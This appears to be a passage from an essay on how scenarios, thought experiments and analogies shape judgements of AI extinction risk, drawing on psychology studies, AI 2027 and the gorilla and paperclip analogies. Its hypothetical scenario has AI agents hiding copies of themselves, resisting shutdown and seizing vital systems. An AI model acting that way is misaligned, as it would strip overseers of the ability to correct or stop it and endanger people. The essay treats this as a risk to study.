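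So a scenario may raise a reader's estimate even if the reader hasn't judged whether its steps make sense. Carroll's experiment doesn't show how large that effect would be, because it compared students who had imagined opposite results with each other, not with students who had imagined nothing. In a second experiment, imagining a good season for a college football team made students more likely to predict an invitation to a major bowl game, but did not affect their predictions of the team's record.

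Imagining an event can also make it seem less likely. *Imagining Can Heighten or Lower the Perceived Likelihood of Contracting a Disease* (Sherman, Cialdini and colleagues, 2012) describes an experiment in which students read about a disease and imagined catching it. Imagining familiar symptoms, such as headaches and muscle aches, made infection seem more likely, but trying to imagine symptoms that were hard to picture, such as an inflamed liver, made it seem less likely. The students apparently took the difficulty of imagining the disease as a sign that they wouldn't get it.

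Human extinction is hard to picture. A scenario could help by breaking it into events that readers can picture. But asking readers to imagine extinction without showing what leads up to it may make them think it is less likely.

### What a scenario says about the outcome

Suppose a writer extends the freight scenario to six steps:

1. Firms let AI agents rent servers without asking anyone.
2. Training rewards agents that keep spare copies of themselves.
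3. Developers fail to find the copies.
4. The agents resist an attempt to shut them down.
5. They take control of systems that people need to survive.
6. Humanity dies out.

Suppose also that a reader thinks each step is 80% likely if all the earlier ones have happened. The probability of the whole scenario is then

0.8⁶ ≈ 0.26

A reader may find every step in a scenario likely even though the whole scenario probably won't happen as described. If each of six steps has an 80% chance of happening given the steps before it, the whole scenario has a 26% chance, and a seventh such step would lower that to 21%.

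But the reader wants to know how likely extinction is, and extinction doesn't depend on this one scenario:

P(extinction) = P(extinction by this path) + P(extinction by any other path)

The 26% is therefore a minimum. If all the other paths together add 10%, the total is 36%. Someone who began at 1% because they couldn't think of any way for AI to kill everyone can't accept all six figures and stay at 1%. The legitimate use of a scenario in persuasion is to give a reader who sees no path one path to examine. Few readers would put step five at 80%, but those who reject that figure would know which step they doubt.

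It also helps to separate the steps that the outcome needs from details that set the scene. If a scenario says firms will first let agents rent servers in 2028, and they do so in 2031, the date was wrong, though the danger is much the same. But if every path to extinction requires step five, in which AI gains power over things people depend on, a good objection to that step counts against every path.

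Sceptics can misuse the multiplication too. Someone who gives each of the six steps a 50% chance gets 1.6%, and could get a smaller number by splitting the same path into twelve steps at 50% each. The calculation is valid only if each probability assumes that the earlier steps have already happened. If agents have already hidden copies of themselves and resisted a shutdown, step five is more likely than it seems today.

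### Unpacking an event

The psychologists Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler explained many of these results in *Support Theory* (1994). They proposed that people assign probabilities to descriptions of events, so that two descriptions of the same event can get different probabilities. In the theory, the judged probability of a hypothesis H against its alternative A is

P(H, A) = s(H) / [s(H) + s(A)]

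where s is the support a person finds for a description, meaning the strength of the evidence that comes to mind. Replacing a general description with a list of specific possibilities, which psychologists call unpacking, usually increases its support. It may remind people of something they had overlooked or draw their attention to something they already knew.

A reader's estimate of the probability of an AI catastrophe can change even if they learn no new facts about AI. For example, if "AI causes a catastrophe" has a support of 1 for a reader and "it doesn't" has a support of 9, they judge the probability of catastrophe to be 1/10, or 10%. A detailed scenario that doubles the support for catastrophe raises their estimate to 2/11, or 18%. If the writer then describes several ways people could prevent the catastrophe, and this raises the support for the other side from 9 to 12, the estimate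 falls to 2/14, or 14%.

*Probability Judgment in Medicine* (Redelmeier, Koehler and colleagues, 1995) found both helpful and harmful versions of this effect among doctors. In one test, 59 Stanford doctors read about a young woman with abdominal pain. Half estimated the chances of two named diagnoses and "none of the above", and gave "none of the above" 50% on average. The others saw a list with three more diagnoses, including appendicitis, and gave those three and "none of the above" a total of 69%, although together these covered the same possibilities as "none of the above" on the shorter list. The longer list also cut the average estimate for gastroenteritis from 31% to 16%. Some doctors had apparently forgotten the unlisted illnesses or given them too little weight.

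In another test, 52 doctors in Tel Aviv read about a man in hospital after a heart attack. Each estimated the chance of only one of four outcomes, from death in hospital to surviving more than ten years. The averages were 14%, 26%, 55% and 69%, which add up to 164% instead of 100%. The doctors gave too much weight to whichever outcome they were asked about, because the alternatives remained vague.

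Unpacking therefore corrects a judgement when it adds real possibilities that a person had neglected, and inflates it when only one side is described in detail. A scenario about extinction can do both, because it shows an unconvinced reader a path they had missed but leaves "things turn out all right" as a single vague phrase. Redelmeier and colleagues recommend comparing possibilities described in equal detail. To do this for AI, the writer would also have to describe how developers might catch the hidden copies, how governments might stop the training or why the agents might never want to resist.

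Adding detail to a scenario doesn't always make it seem more likely. In *Judging the Probability of Representative and Unrepresentative Unpackings*, Hadjichristidis, Sloman and Wisniewski (2001) asked 162 students questions such as how likely it was that a happy eight-year-old who loved stuffed animals hated some types of pets. Across the problems, the average answer was 56% for the general description and about the same, 57%, when the question included a typical example ("tarantulas or some other types of pets"), but only 45% when the example was untypical ("horses or some other types of pets"). Sloman, Rottenstreich and colleagues found the same pattern in *Typical versus atypical unpacking and superadditive probability judgment*. In the six studies of *Unpacking Unpacking*, Redden and Frederick (2011) also found that detail could make an event seem less likely, especially when people could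 easily have thought of the details themselves. They attribute this to the added complexity making the event harder to take in.

In the original theory, adding a possibility can't reduce support, so these findings require a change to it. They also suggest that scenario writers can lose support by giving a bizarre example of how AI might kill people. Readers may judge the whole category by that example, and "AI causes human extinction" could have been more persuasive on its own.

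### Two disaster films

Films have shown detailed catastrophes to far larger audiences than any experiment could reach. On 20 November 1983 the American network ABC broadcast *The Day After*, in which a conflict over Germany escalates into nuclear war. The film follows people in and around Lawrence, Kansas, before and after the missiles land, and ends with a note that a real war would probably be worse. More than 80 million Americans watched. Campaigners for a freeze on nuclear weapons held viewing parties, conservatives predicted hysteria, and psychologists ran surveys.

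The surveys disagree about how much the film did:

| Study | Whom it questioned, and when | What changed | What did not change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adams | 510 people before and 418 others after, on the evening of the broadcast | More people refused to say whether Reagan or his rival Mondale was likelier to preside over a nuclear war (47% to 58%) | Views on a freeze, and on how likely and how severe a nuclear war would be |
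| Nelson and Slem | 370 students, eight days before and ten days after | Viewers became more anxious and more convinced of the harm a war would do | Attitudes to arms control |
| Schofield and Pavelchak | Households, two weeks before and again afterwards | War was more on people's minds, and more people intended to campaign, but they felt less able to make a difference | Not reported |

The first row comes from *Before and After "The Day After"* (Adams, 1984). Samples of that size could have missed a shift of five or six points. A later article on the study, *Before and after the day after* (Crossen, Smith and colleagues, 1986), also looked at messages to the White House, Congress and anti-nuclear groups, and found no new mass movement. *Fallout From The Day After* (Schofield and Pavelchak, 1989) objected that such polls had concentrated on government policy and missed the psychological effects.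 It described a depressive reaction in which people rated their chances of surviving a nuclear war lower than before and were less keen to survive one.

The timing may explain part of the conflict. Schofield and Pavelchak found that many of the changes had also occurred in people who hadn't watched, which they attribute to the weeks of controversy around the film. Adams's first interviews took place only hours before the broadcast, after the publicity had already had its effect, so comparing them with interviews later that evening would miss that effect. But Schofield and Pavelchak had no comparison group that hadn't been exposed to the news, and other events could have depressed people too, such as the Soviet Union's walkout from arms talks in Geneva three days after the broadcast.

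*Attitudes about Arms Control and Effects of "The Day After"* (Nelson and Slem, 1984) offers the most useful explanation for why the film didn't change policy views. Students' attitudes to arms control depended on several beliefs, including what they thought the Soviet Union wanted, and the film dealt with few of them. It showed what a nuclear war would do to Kansas, and both sides of the debate could accept that picture. Reagan said that the film told people nothing they didn't already know and that his policies were meant to prevent such a war.

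Fiske (1986), in *Adult Beliefs, Feelings, and Actions Regarding Nuclear War*, reviewed more than 50 studies and found that ordinary Americans already imagined nuclear war as total destruction. About 70% rated their own chances of survival as poor, and 77% supported a mutual freeze. But they thought such a war fairly unlikely, seldom worried about it and did nothing. Most of the detail the film added was therefore about destruction that most viewers already expected. The film also didn't cause the panic that some had feared. *Emotional Responses to a Televised Nuclear Holocaust Film* (1986), a telephone survey of parents the next night, found that it had not been very upsetting overall, and the counselling hotlines stayed largely quiet.

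Averages also don't measure the effect on the few viewers with real power. Reagan later wrote that the film "left me greatly depressed" and more determined to prevent a nuclear war, but it had no immediately noticeable effect on his foreign policy.

In the 2004 film *The Day After Tomorrow*, global warming disrupts ocean currents and brings on a new ice age within days. Anthony Leiserowitz's US survey found that people who had seen the film were more worried about global warming than people who hadn't, though worried people may have been more likely to see it. In Britain, Thomas Lowe and colleagues questioned filmgoers before and after a showing. The film raised their concern about climate change but lowered their belief that it would lead to extreme events, and they had trouble telling the science from the drama. If the filmmakers had wanted people to expect such events, a slower, less dramatic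 disaster would have worked better.

In 1983, the public already knew how a nuclear war would kill people, but many people don't see how AI would cause harm at all. A scenario about AI therefore has more to add by explaining how a catastrophe would happen than by describing its aftermath.

### Scenarios written to test one's own thinking

Writing a scenario can be useful even if nobody else reads it. In 2021 AI Impacts started a project in which people wrote "vignettes" about the future of AI. Most were year-by-year histories of how AI might develop and what it would do to society. Other participants pointed out what seemed implausible, and the writers revised their vignettes.

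Writing a detailed scenario forces people to spell out vague beliefs. Someone may believe both that AI will soon do most research and that governments won't react until it is too late. To write a scenario where both happen, they have to decide what officials read in the newspapers that year and why the officials ignore it. If every version feels absurd, one of the beliefs probably needs to change. Tversky and Kahneman think scenarios are useful for stimulating the imagination and showing that an outcome is feasible, but can mislead badly as the main tool for estimating probabilities.

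Writers can also be persuaded by their own stories. Repeatedly imagining a future event makes it seem more likely, and someone who spends months writing a scenario imagines it far more often than any reader does. Criticism from the other participants partly corrects for this, provided they don't all share the writer's assumptions.

One product of the project was *What 2026 Looks Like*, by Daniel Kokotajlo, who later worked at OpenAI. He had meant to continue the story until AI matched people at everything, but "chickened out" and stopped at 2026.

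### AI 2027

Kokotajlo and four co-authors published *AI 2027* in April 2025. It describes, month by month, how a fictional American company automates its own research while racing a Chinese rival. By March 2027 the company has an AI that outperforms the best human programmers, and ever more capable systems soon follow. In one ending, the company slows down and keeps control. In the other, according to the Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity*, AI kills all humans by mid-2030 to make room for solar panels and data centres.

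AI 2027 has reached unusually powerful readers. Vice President JD Vance indicated in a May 2025 interview that he had read it, and in September 2026 Kokotajlo testified before a US Senate subcommittee, according to the AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario. But a scenario can reach such readers without persuading them. The experts in Field's experiment who read Leopold Aschenbrenner's similarly vivid scenario changed their opinions no more than those who read a control article.

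Critics attacked the scenario's form and its forecast. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus called it a work of fiction, not of science. A physicist who writes as "titotal" went through the model behind the dates and argued that its steeply accelerating curve had little basis in theory or data. FutureSearch's forecasters, who had studied the models before publication, had expected the programming milestone to take longer (FutureSearch, 2026).

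The title caused the most trouble, because many readers took 2027 as the date by which the authors expected these things to happen. Yet Kokotajlo wrote on X that "our timelines were longer than 2027 when we published". The authors had chosen roughly the year they thought most likely, which can be much earlier than the median, the date by which they gave the event a 50% chance of happening. Suppose a forecaster gives 2027 a 20% chance, 2028 15%, each of the next three years 10% and everything later the remaining 35%. The most likely year is 2027, but the total doesn't pass 50% until 2030.

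When AI Futures Project published a new model at the end of 2025, newspapers presented the changed forecasts as a delay to the apocalypse. The Irish Examiner reported that the forecasters now expected AI to code autonomously in the early 2030s and put superintelligence in 2034. AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026) says such articles contained "substantial errors". At about that time, Kokotajlo's own median was late 2029 for a similar milestone, the point at which a leading AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reports that the median had moved earlier, to mid-2028, by April 2026. AI Futures Project's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved the forecasts slightly earlier again in August.

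As of December 2026, it is too early to say whether the scenario is right or wrong, because its decisive year hasn't begun. FutureSearch judged in the spring that parts of it had started to come true. Its authors expect programming to be automated roughly a year later than in the story. That delay matters to anyone planning for 2027, but it has little bearing on whether the events will happen at all.

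The dates did have the clear advantage that people could check them. The AI Futures Project has graded its predictions for 2025 and now plans to revise its forecasts every quarter. A scenario set "in the near future" would have avoided some embarrassing headlines, but nobody could have shown it was wrong.

### Probabilities, alternatives and notes

To get the benefits of a scenario without misleading anyone, a writer can offer several, state how likely each one is and mark which parts are guesses, though each of these precautions has a drawback.

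Describing several scenarios with different causes shows that the danger doesn't depend on one story. But giving a probability for each can make the danger seem smaller than it is. In *The Unlikelihood Effect*, Karmarkar and Kupor (2022) told 376 people that everyone had a 58% chance of catching an infection from a flea bite. One group read about a single kind of flea, another about seven kinds, and a third about the same seven with the probability for each, such as 8%. Participants then rated the likelihood of infection on a slider without numbers, scored from 0 to 100. The average was 56 for one kind of flea, 61 for seven kinds, and 48 for seven kinds with probabilities.

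All three groups had read the same total. Naming more causes made the event feel more likely, as support theory predicts, but putting a small probability beside each cause reduced that feeling by more. A report that lists four routes to extinction at 3% each may therefore worry readers less than one that gives only the total of 12%. Naming the routes without their individual probabilities may worry them more. Stating the total is honest, but it doesn't guarantee that readers' sense of the risk will match it.

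Counts may help readers judge the probability of a scenario better than percentages do. Tversky and Kahneman asked students what percentage of men in a health survey had had a heart attack, and what percentage were both over 55 and had had one. The second figure can't be higher, but 65% of the students gave a higher one. When asked instead how many of 100 men fit each description, only 25% made this error. The error rate fell to 11% when students also had to say how many of the 100 were over 55. A scenario writer could ask readers to picture 100 possible futures, then say in how many of them the agents hide copies, in how many of those a shutdown fails, and so on. Readers would see the number shrink at each step. Nobody has shown that this works for a long and frightening story, and the futures would be imaginary, unlike the men in a survey.

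Labeling a scenario "one possibility, not a prediction" only helps if readers remember the label. The closest test is Green and Brock's work with fact and fiction labels. Some students forgot the labels, which made no difference to beliefs even when students remembered them. Those labels concerned the past, and a probability attached to a forecast might have a different effect. The coverage of *AI 2027* isn't encouraging, since people repeated the year in the title even though its authors' longer timelines were public.

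## Intuition pumps, analogies and metaphors

Events can prove a dated scenario like *AI 2027* wrong. Thought experiments and analogies carry less of that risk because they usually make no forecast, but without a forecast, nobody can test them by waiting to see what happens. The best available test comes from the debate in which Daniel Dennett named such thought experiments "intuition pumps".

In 1980 the philosopher John Searle asked readers to imagine a man who knows no Chinese, alone in a room with a rule book in English. People outside pass in questions written in Chinese. The man looks up the symbols, copies out the reply the rules prescribe and passes it back. His answers are so good that the people outside think they are writing to a Chinese speaker. Searle argued that because the man understands none of the Chinese, a computer that follows a program understands nothing either, however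 well it converses.

Dennett (1980), in *The milk of human intentionality*, replied that Searle's thought experiment was an intuition pump. *The Art and Science of Intuition Pumping*, an essay on Dennett's method, quotes his description of such a device as typically "a persuader or pedagogical tool" and not a means of discovery. In his account, a speaker who has already seen the truth uses the device to get others to see it. Dennett was fond of intuition pumps but thought Searle's misled people.

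Dennett's later remarks were kinder, though not entirely consistent. In "Intuition Pumps", a chapter in a book edited by Brockman (1996), he said the term was derogatory when first used, but he also called thought experiments such as Plato's cave the real legacy of philosophy. In a 2013 book he objected to people who had taken the term as an insult, and by then he also thought intuition pumps could help people work out which parts of a problem matter. Even a bad one can do this if it leads its audience to notice a faulty assumption.

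### Turning the knobs

In a video lesson, *An Introduction to Intuition Pumps*, Dennett calls these stories "little persuasion machines" and advises people to "turn the knobs" before trusting one. Turning the knobs, a phrase from the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter, means changing one detail of the story at a time and checking whether the conclusion still seems obvious. If changing a detail that shouldn't matter removes the intuition, that detail was producing it.

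Hofstadter and Dennett found at least five "knobs", or details that can be varied, in Searle's Chinese room thought experiment, including the room's size, the speed of the work and who or what is inside. The description of the paper mattered too. Searle had written of "bits of paper", and Hofstadter complained that this made readers picture far too simple a program. Hofstadter then misquoted the phrase as "a few slips", and Searle protested that the change misrepresented his argument. Dennett replied that if such a small change made a difference, readers ought to know about it.

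The test works on the courier story too. If the parcels become letters, the courier still takes the back door, but a courier who also cares about obeying the guard goes home. So the conclusion depends on the words "cares about nothing else". That isn't a flaw in the story, because a courier's aims should affect what the courier does. But it does mean a critic should ask whether real AI systems have aims like that. Experiments on AI systems might answer this question, but more imagining can't.

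A weakness of the test is that people can disagree about which changes should matter. Two opposite intuitions can also both survive many changes. *The Art and Science of Intuition Pumping* suggests that neither story should count as an argument in such cases.

### What an imagined case can establish

Hardly anyone objects to using thought experiments to illustrate an idea. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thought Experiments* (1996), philosophers disagree about whether thought experiments can also teach us something new about the world. The physicist Ernst Mach thought they could, because they draw on knowledge people have picked up from experience without putting it into words. The philosopher John Norton thinks they are simply arguments in the form of a story, so they can be no better than their premises.

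The least controversial use of an intuition pump is to refute a general claim by giving one convincing exception. Judith Thomson did this with the claim that an innocent person's right to life always obliges others to keep that person alive. She asked readers to imagine waking up connected to an unconscious violinist who will die unless they stay connected for nine months. Many readers conclude that staying would be generous but that they have no duty to stay.

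Imagination can also mislead. The Roman poet Lucretius argued that space must be infinite by imagining someone who stands at its edge and throws a spear. The spear would either fly on or be stopped by something beyond the edge, so the edge could not be the end of space. The argument seemed sound until mathematicians described spaces that are finite but have no edge, as a circle has a finite length but no end.

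An imagined case can refute the claim that a machine would resist being switched off only if it feared death. The courier fears nothing and still avoids the guard. But the case doesn't show how probable such behaviour is, so it can justify a reader in moving from "impossible" to "possible", but not from 5% to 50%.

Dennett adds that, as a rule of thumb, a thought experiment becomes less useful the further it departs from reality. He also gave intuitions no special authority. *Science as Intuition Pump* (Williams and Barwich, 2025) explains that he expected people to revise them in the light of science. So anyone who finds it obvious that software can or can't have goals should be willing to look at how AI systems behave.

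### Humans and other apes

The most common analogy for AI risk compares people with gorillas or chimpanzees. The computer scientist Stuart Russell calls it the gorilla problem. According to the Taipei Times (2024), the ancestors of modern gorillas gave rise by chance to the human lineage about ten million years ago. The two species still share almost 98% of their genes, but humans developed much bigger brains and came to dominate the world.

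AI Impacts' *Second species argument for AI x-risk* sets the analogy out as premises and a conclusion. In a slightly simplified form, it runs:

1. Humans control what happens to other animals mainly because humans have superior cognitive abilities.
2. AI will have cognitive abilities superior to those of humans.
3. So humans will no longer control what happens, and the future will be worth far less than it could have been.

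The second of the conclusion's two claims needs a further assumption about what AI would want. Richard Ngo, a researcher quoted by AI Impacts, states this assumption openly with the words "if they don't want to obey us". The analogy also supports loss of control better than extinction, because gorillas still exist, though only where people leave them enough forest. Being stuck in that position permanently would still be an existential catastrophe for humanity.

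One objection to the first premise is that humans owe their power less to individual intelligence than to culture, which lets each generation build on what earlier ones wrote down. A lone human in a forest has no great advantage over a gorilla. This is a good objection to the premise as stated, but it gives little reason to worry less about AI, because AI systems learn from the same written culture and may gain the same advantage.

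*The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk* (Richards, Agüera y Arcas et al.) objects that intelligence doesn't decide which species die out. When plants spread rapidly in the Late Devonian period, they changed the atmosphere and probably helped to kill off three-quarters of all species, many of them more intelligent than plants. This refutes the claim that the more intelligent species always wins, but the analogy depends only on the weaker claim that superior intelligence can give one species power over another, as it has for humans. The plants also did their damage without hostility, which is how many people who worry about AI expect a catastrophe to happen.

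The rest of the dispute concerns how far AI resembles early humans. At least six details differ.

| Detail | Humans and gorillas | AI and humans |
|---|---|---|
| Design | Gorillas had no say in what humans became | Developers choose what to train AI for |
| Drives | Evolution favoured humans who survived and had children | Training favours whatever earns a high score |
| Learning | Humans learned little from gorillas | Language models learn from human writing |
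| Copying | Humans take years to raise a child | People can copy a program almost instantly |
| Inspection | Gorillas can't examine a human brain | Developers can read every number in an AI system |
| Dependence | Humans don't need gorillas | AI needs people for electricity, chips and repairs |

**Design.** If gorillas had been able to design humans, they would presumably have made humans who loved gorillas. AI developers have a chance to design systems that care about people, but Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares doubt that they can do so reliably. *Brittle Unpredictable Proxies*, on the website for their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that evolution "trained" our ancestors only to pass on their genes, but people eat because they like tasty food, not as part of a plan to have more children. An AI system could likewise come to want something that was only correlated with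 high scores during training.

Critics reply that developers, unlike evolution, choose both the training data and the behaviour they reward. Some prefer to compare training with dog breeding, which has produced mostly friendly animals. Each side is then defending its view of one analogy with another, and the new analogies need testing too, since breeders, for instance, have never had to control a dog more intelligent than they were.

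**Drives.** Suppose early humans had been just as clever but hadn't cared whether they survived or spread. Gorillas would probably have kept much more of their forest. The ape analogy therefore relies heavily on an unstated factor, human ambition. *The Selfish Machine* explains that natural selection is ruthlessly competitive, so any creature that evolved is likely to share human vices such as a hunger for power. Optimists point out that AI did not evolve in this way. The usual answer is that a system with almost any goal has a reason to stay switched on and gain resources, even without an inborn urge to survive. That answer may be right, but it is a direct argument that the ape analogy does not support.

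According to a summary of the researcher Quintin Pope's *My Objections to "We're All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky"*, training on human writing makes AI more like humans, so AI might learn human kindness along with human grammar. But the gorilla analogy is about what humans did to other apes, so a more humanlike AI would fit it better. Some people cut down the gorillas' forests, and others set up reserves to protect the gorillas. A critic who relies on the resemblance between AI and humans has to explain why AI would take after the second group.

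Unlike humans, AI programs can be copied, which mostly makes the danger worse than in the gorilla analogy. Humans needed many thousands of years to outnumber the other apes, whereas a company can run a new copy of a program as soon as it has a free computer. If one copy learns something useful, the others can have it too. But developers can also run the same copy through thousands of tests before they release it, which gorillas could never do with humans.

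**Inspection.** Developers can measure what happens inside an AI system and alter it directly, which critics of the analogy regard as one of the developers' greatest advantages. But developers can read the numbers without understanding them. AI Impacts points out that developers made the AI systems of 2024 by repeatedly adjusting random ones until they behaved as desired, so people didn't know what mechanisms the finished systems used. How much the ability to inspect and alter AI systems weakens the analogy depends on how quickly researchers learn to interpret what they can see.

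**Dependence.** Richards and colleagues put most weight on this difference. They argue that AI can't mine metals, build chip factories or maintain power stations by itself, so a superintelligent system would see that it needed people and try to preserve them, which they expect to lead to cooperation. They concede that if machines did all of this work, a superintelligent AI might decide that humans were superfluous. Their objection is therefore strong for as long as the dependence lasts. They think full automation will take a long time and give people many chances to step in, but that is a forecast about robotics and politics, which the comparison with apes can't test.

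After these changes, the analogy still shows that intelligence can give one species power over another, and that the weaker one may then depend on what the stronger one wants. This is weaker than the analogy's conclusion but still worth saying. Whether AI would want something harmful, and whether people could stop it, depends on details that differ between the two cases. Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who has written at length about AI risk, seems to use the analogy with this limit in mind. In a passage that AI Impacts quotes, Carlsmith admits that it is "very far from airtight logic" but often chooses it when there is time for only two sentences.

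It may not be the most persuasive choice even then, since arguments about misuse or speed did better in AI Impacts' informal polls.

### Sparrows, paperclips and chess

The philosopher Nick Bostrom opens *Superintelligence* (2014) with a fable. Some sparrows decide that an owl could help them build nests and keep watch for the cat, so they set out to find an owl egg. One sparrow asks whether they should first learn how to tame an owl. The others reply that finding an egg will be hard enough and that they can learn to tame the owl afterwards. Bostrom leaves the story unfinished.

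The sparrow fable is about doing things in the right order. It can show that sparrows who don't know which egg they will find should think about taming the bird before it hatches. Readers often take the fable as a claim that AI is a natural predator. The choice of an owl encourages this reading, since the plan would seem merely odd if the sparrows were looking for a pigeon's egg. But the fable can't show that AI resembles an owl rather than a pigeon.

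In a 2003 paper, Bostrom described a paperclip maximiser, an extremely intelligent system whose only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. It turns the Earth, and then more and more of space, into paperclip factories. Bostrom used the example to argue that great intelligence doesn't guarantee sensible goals, and that even a harmless-sounding goal can lead to disaster. Many people take it as a prediction about a careless order in a factory, and object that such an intelligent machine would know what its owner really meant. It probably would, but it could know what its owner wanted without wanting the same thing.

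The paperclip example would lead to the same conclusion if the system made stamps, so the silliness of the object is irrelevant. The words "as many as possible" matter much more, because a system that was satisfied with a thousand paperclips would have far less reason to take over the planet. Anyone who uses the example therefore needs a separate reason to think that real systems would have goals without limits.

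Yudkowsky often uses chess to answer people who ask exactly how AI would defeat humanity. Someone who plays against the best chess program can be sure of losing without knowing which moves will beat them. Anyone who could predict all the program's moves could play just as well. The example shows that it can be reasonable to predict an outcome without being able to describe how it will happen, so a warning doesn't have to include a detailed scenario.

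The chess example doesn't show that a contest between AI and humanity would resemble chess. In chess, the rules give the players opposing goals and equal forces. If a chess program has to start without its queen and both rooks, a good club player has an excellent chance of beating it. Humanity would start with the power stations, the armies and the off switches, and people disagree about how much intelligence it would take to overcome that advantage. Listeners who take the chess example as proof that AI would win overlook these differences, as do speakers who present it that way.

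### Do people learn from imagined cases?

Many intuition pumps leave the last step of the reasoning to the audience. *Inconsistencies Among Beliefs as a Basis for Learning via Thought Experiments* (Bascandziev, 2020) tested whether people take that step by giving physics problems to 575 American adults. In one problem, a mechanical claw drops a ball inside a train moving at a constant 100 miles per hour. The ball lands directly below the claw, but many people think it will land farther back because they believe it loses forward speed once the claw lets go.

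Participants answered four such problems, then four easier ones whose answers contradicted the common mistake. One of the easier problems was whether a person standing on the spinning Earth feels a push backwards. Most people correctly said no, and they were more confident about these answers than about the earlier ones. Everyone then tried the original four problems again. One group received no help beyond the easier problems. A second group had read a note before the easier problems asking them to think about how their new answers related to their old ones. A third group had seen the conclusion spelled out after the easier problems.

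| Group | Average score before (out of 4) | Average score after |
|---|---|---|
| No further help | 2.37 | 2.43 |
| Note asking them to compare answers | 2.35 | 2.75 |
| Conclusion spelled out | 2.23 | 2.61 |

The thought experiments alone made almost no difference. With either kind of help, scores rose by about 0.27 standard deviations. Participants may have guessed that the researcher wanted them to change their answers, but that can't fully explain the rise. More than half of the original answers were right, so changing them at random would have lowered the average score.

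If a speaker tells the sparrow fable without explaining it, some listeners will therefore agree that the sparrows are foolish but never connect this with AI companies. The argument about a parent's own blind child raised donations without stating its last premise, but few people need help to see that other children matter too. The link between an owl egg and a computer program is much less obvious. Even stating the conclusion doesn't guarantee that people will apply it. In the third group, 74% agreed with the conclusion, but only 65% of their later answers were consistent with it.

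Arguments can also change how people judge the imagined case itself. In one experiment, philosophers gave 1,665 people one of three stories about someone who reaches a true belief by luck. In one story, John reads the time from a clock that happens to be right because it stopped exactly 24 hours earlier. Across the three stories, 54% of those who read no argument said the character had knowledge, compared with 66% of those who read an argument for that view and 44% of those who read an argument against it.

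The quality of the argument seemed to matter. In an earlier experiment with a similar clock story, a poor argument that John had knowledge had almost no effect, while a better one raised agreement from 17% to 25%. But the answer options may have mattered even more. The earlier experiment asked people to choose between "really knows" and "only believes". When the later experiment offered "knows" and "does not know" instead, 45% of people who had read no argument said that John had knowledge. The story had also changed slightly, so the options may not explain the whole difference.

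These findings are a reason not to treat an audience's first reaction to a thought experiment as proof. A critic can change some of those reactions by giving a good reason to see the case differently. The participants had probably never thought about the stopped clock before, so people with settled views on AI may be harder to persuade in either direction.

### Metaphors and human-like wording

A metaphor can suggest a comparison in a single word. In the best-known experiments, published in 2011, the psychologists Paul Thibodeau and Lera Boroditsky gave people a short report about crime in an invented city. The statistics were the same in every report, but some reports called crime a beast and others called it a virus. Readers of the "beast" version were more likely to recommend catching and punishing criminals, by somewhat less than 20 percentage points in the first experiment. Readers of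 the "virus" version leaned more towards social reform. Almost nobody thought the metaphor had influenced them.

Gerard Steen and colleagues repeated the work in 2014 and found no effect of the metaphor. Reading the report made people favour enforcement more, whichever version they saw. Thibodeau and Boroditsky replied in 2015 that opinions about crime had changed since the first experiments, and they found an effect again after accounting for this. An effect that depends so much on how and when researchers measure it is unlikely to be large. In a 2002 meta-analysis, Pradeep Sopory and James Dillard found that metaphors were only slightly more persuasive than literal language (r = 0.07, or about 0.14 SD).

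People who write about AI constantly say that a program "thinks", "decides" or "wants", often without noticing the metaphor. Critics fear that such anthropomorphic language makes the public overestimate what AI can do. *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (Hou, Hao and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 815 US residents. Of these, 718 read a seven- or eight-page packet of neutral articles about either language models or the systems that recommend films and products. Half the packets used human-like language and half avoided it. For example, one version said that nobody fully understands how the models "think and make the decisions they do", and the other that nobody understands "the mechanisms behind them".

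Participants answered questions before and after reading, including whether humans might lose control of AI and whether AI would replace doctors and teachers. Hou and colleagues used Bayes factors to compare how well the answers fit the hypotheses that the wording mattered and that it didn't. Unlike an ordinary significance test, a Bayes factor can provide evidence that an effect is absent or very small. When the researchers pooled the results for the two technologies, the evidence favoured no effect on 12 of 13 measures and was inconclusive on the other. They also cite two earlier studies in which such wording made no overall difference to how people judged AI products.

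The result for loss of control is less certain than the total suggests. The evidence favoured no effect for recommendation systems, and for recommendation systems and language models combined, but was inconclusive for language models alone, which are more relevant to existential risk. The experiment also couldn't detect effects that build up over years of reading claims that computers think. But participants' inattention doesn't explain the result, because the researchers excluded people who failed a reading test, and a separate group who read warnings about AI did change some of their views.

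A writer can choose between "the program wants to stay on" and "the program acts in ways that keep it running" by asking which is clearer and more accurate. The choice probably won't change what readers think of AI after one article, but it may affect the argument that follows. A critic can respond to the first wording by saying that programs don't want anything, which turns the discussion from shutdown to consciousness.

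Hou and colleagues changed only the wording, so their result is weak evidence about full analogies, which add content. Comparing AI to a calculator, for example, makes a different claim about power than comparing our position to that of gorillas among humans. Such comparisons may matter more in law than in opinion polls, since officials often deal with a new technology by asking which older one it resembles. In a 2023 review, the legal scholar Matthijs Maas listed 55 analogies for AI and described earlier disputes in which the choice of analogy had affected how governments regulated the internet. An official who thinks of AI as a weapon will look to arms control treaties for a model, while one who thinks of it as a consumer product will look to safety standards and liability law.

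## Telling people that they are thinking wrongly

Some listeners hear the arguments, scenarios and analogies and still don't worry about human extinction. The speaker may then suspect that they are thinking wrongly. In *Cognitive biases potentially affecting judgement of global risks*, Yudkowsky (2008) makes a detailed case for this, using research on errors that most people make in the same direction.

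One such error comes from judging how common something is by how easily examples come to mind, since nobody can remember an extinction. Yudkowsky's 2006 draft of the chapter compares this with people on flood plains, who often refuse even heavily subsidised insurance, apparently because they treat the worst flood they remember as the worst possible.

Another error is scope neglect, in which people's concern grows much more slowly than the size of a problem. Researchers asked three groups how much extra tax they would accept to save 2,000, 20,000 or 200,000 birds from drowning in oil ponds, and the groups answered $80, $78 and $88 on average. In a study of drinking water, making the stated death rate 600 times higher only quadrupled what people would pay to reduce it. If concern grows this slowly, the death of everyone may feel little worse than the death of millions.

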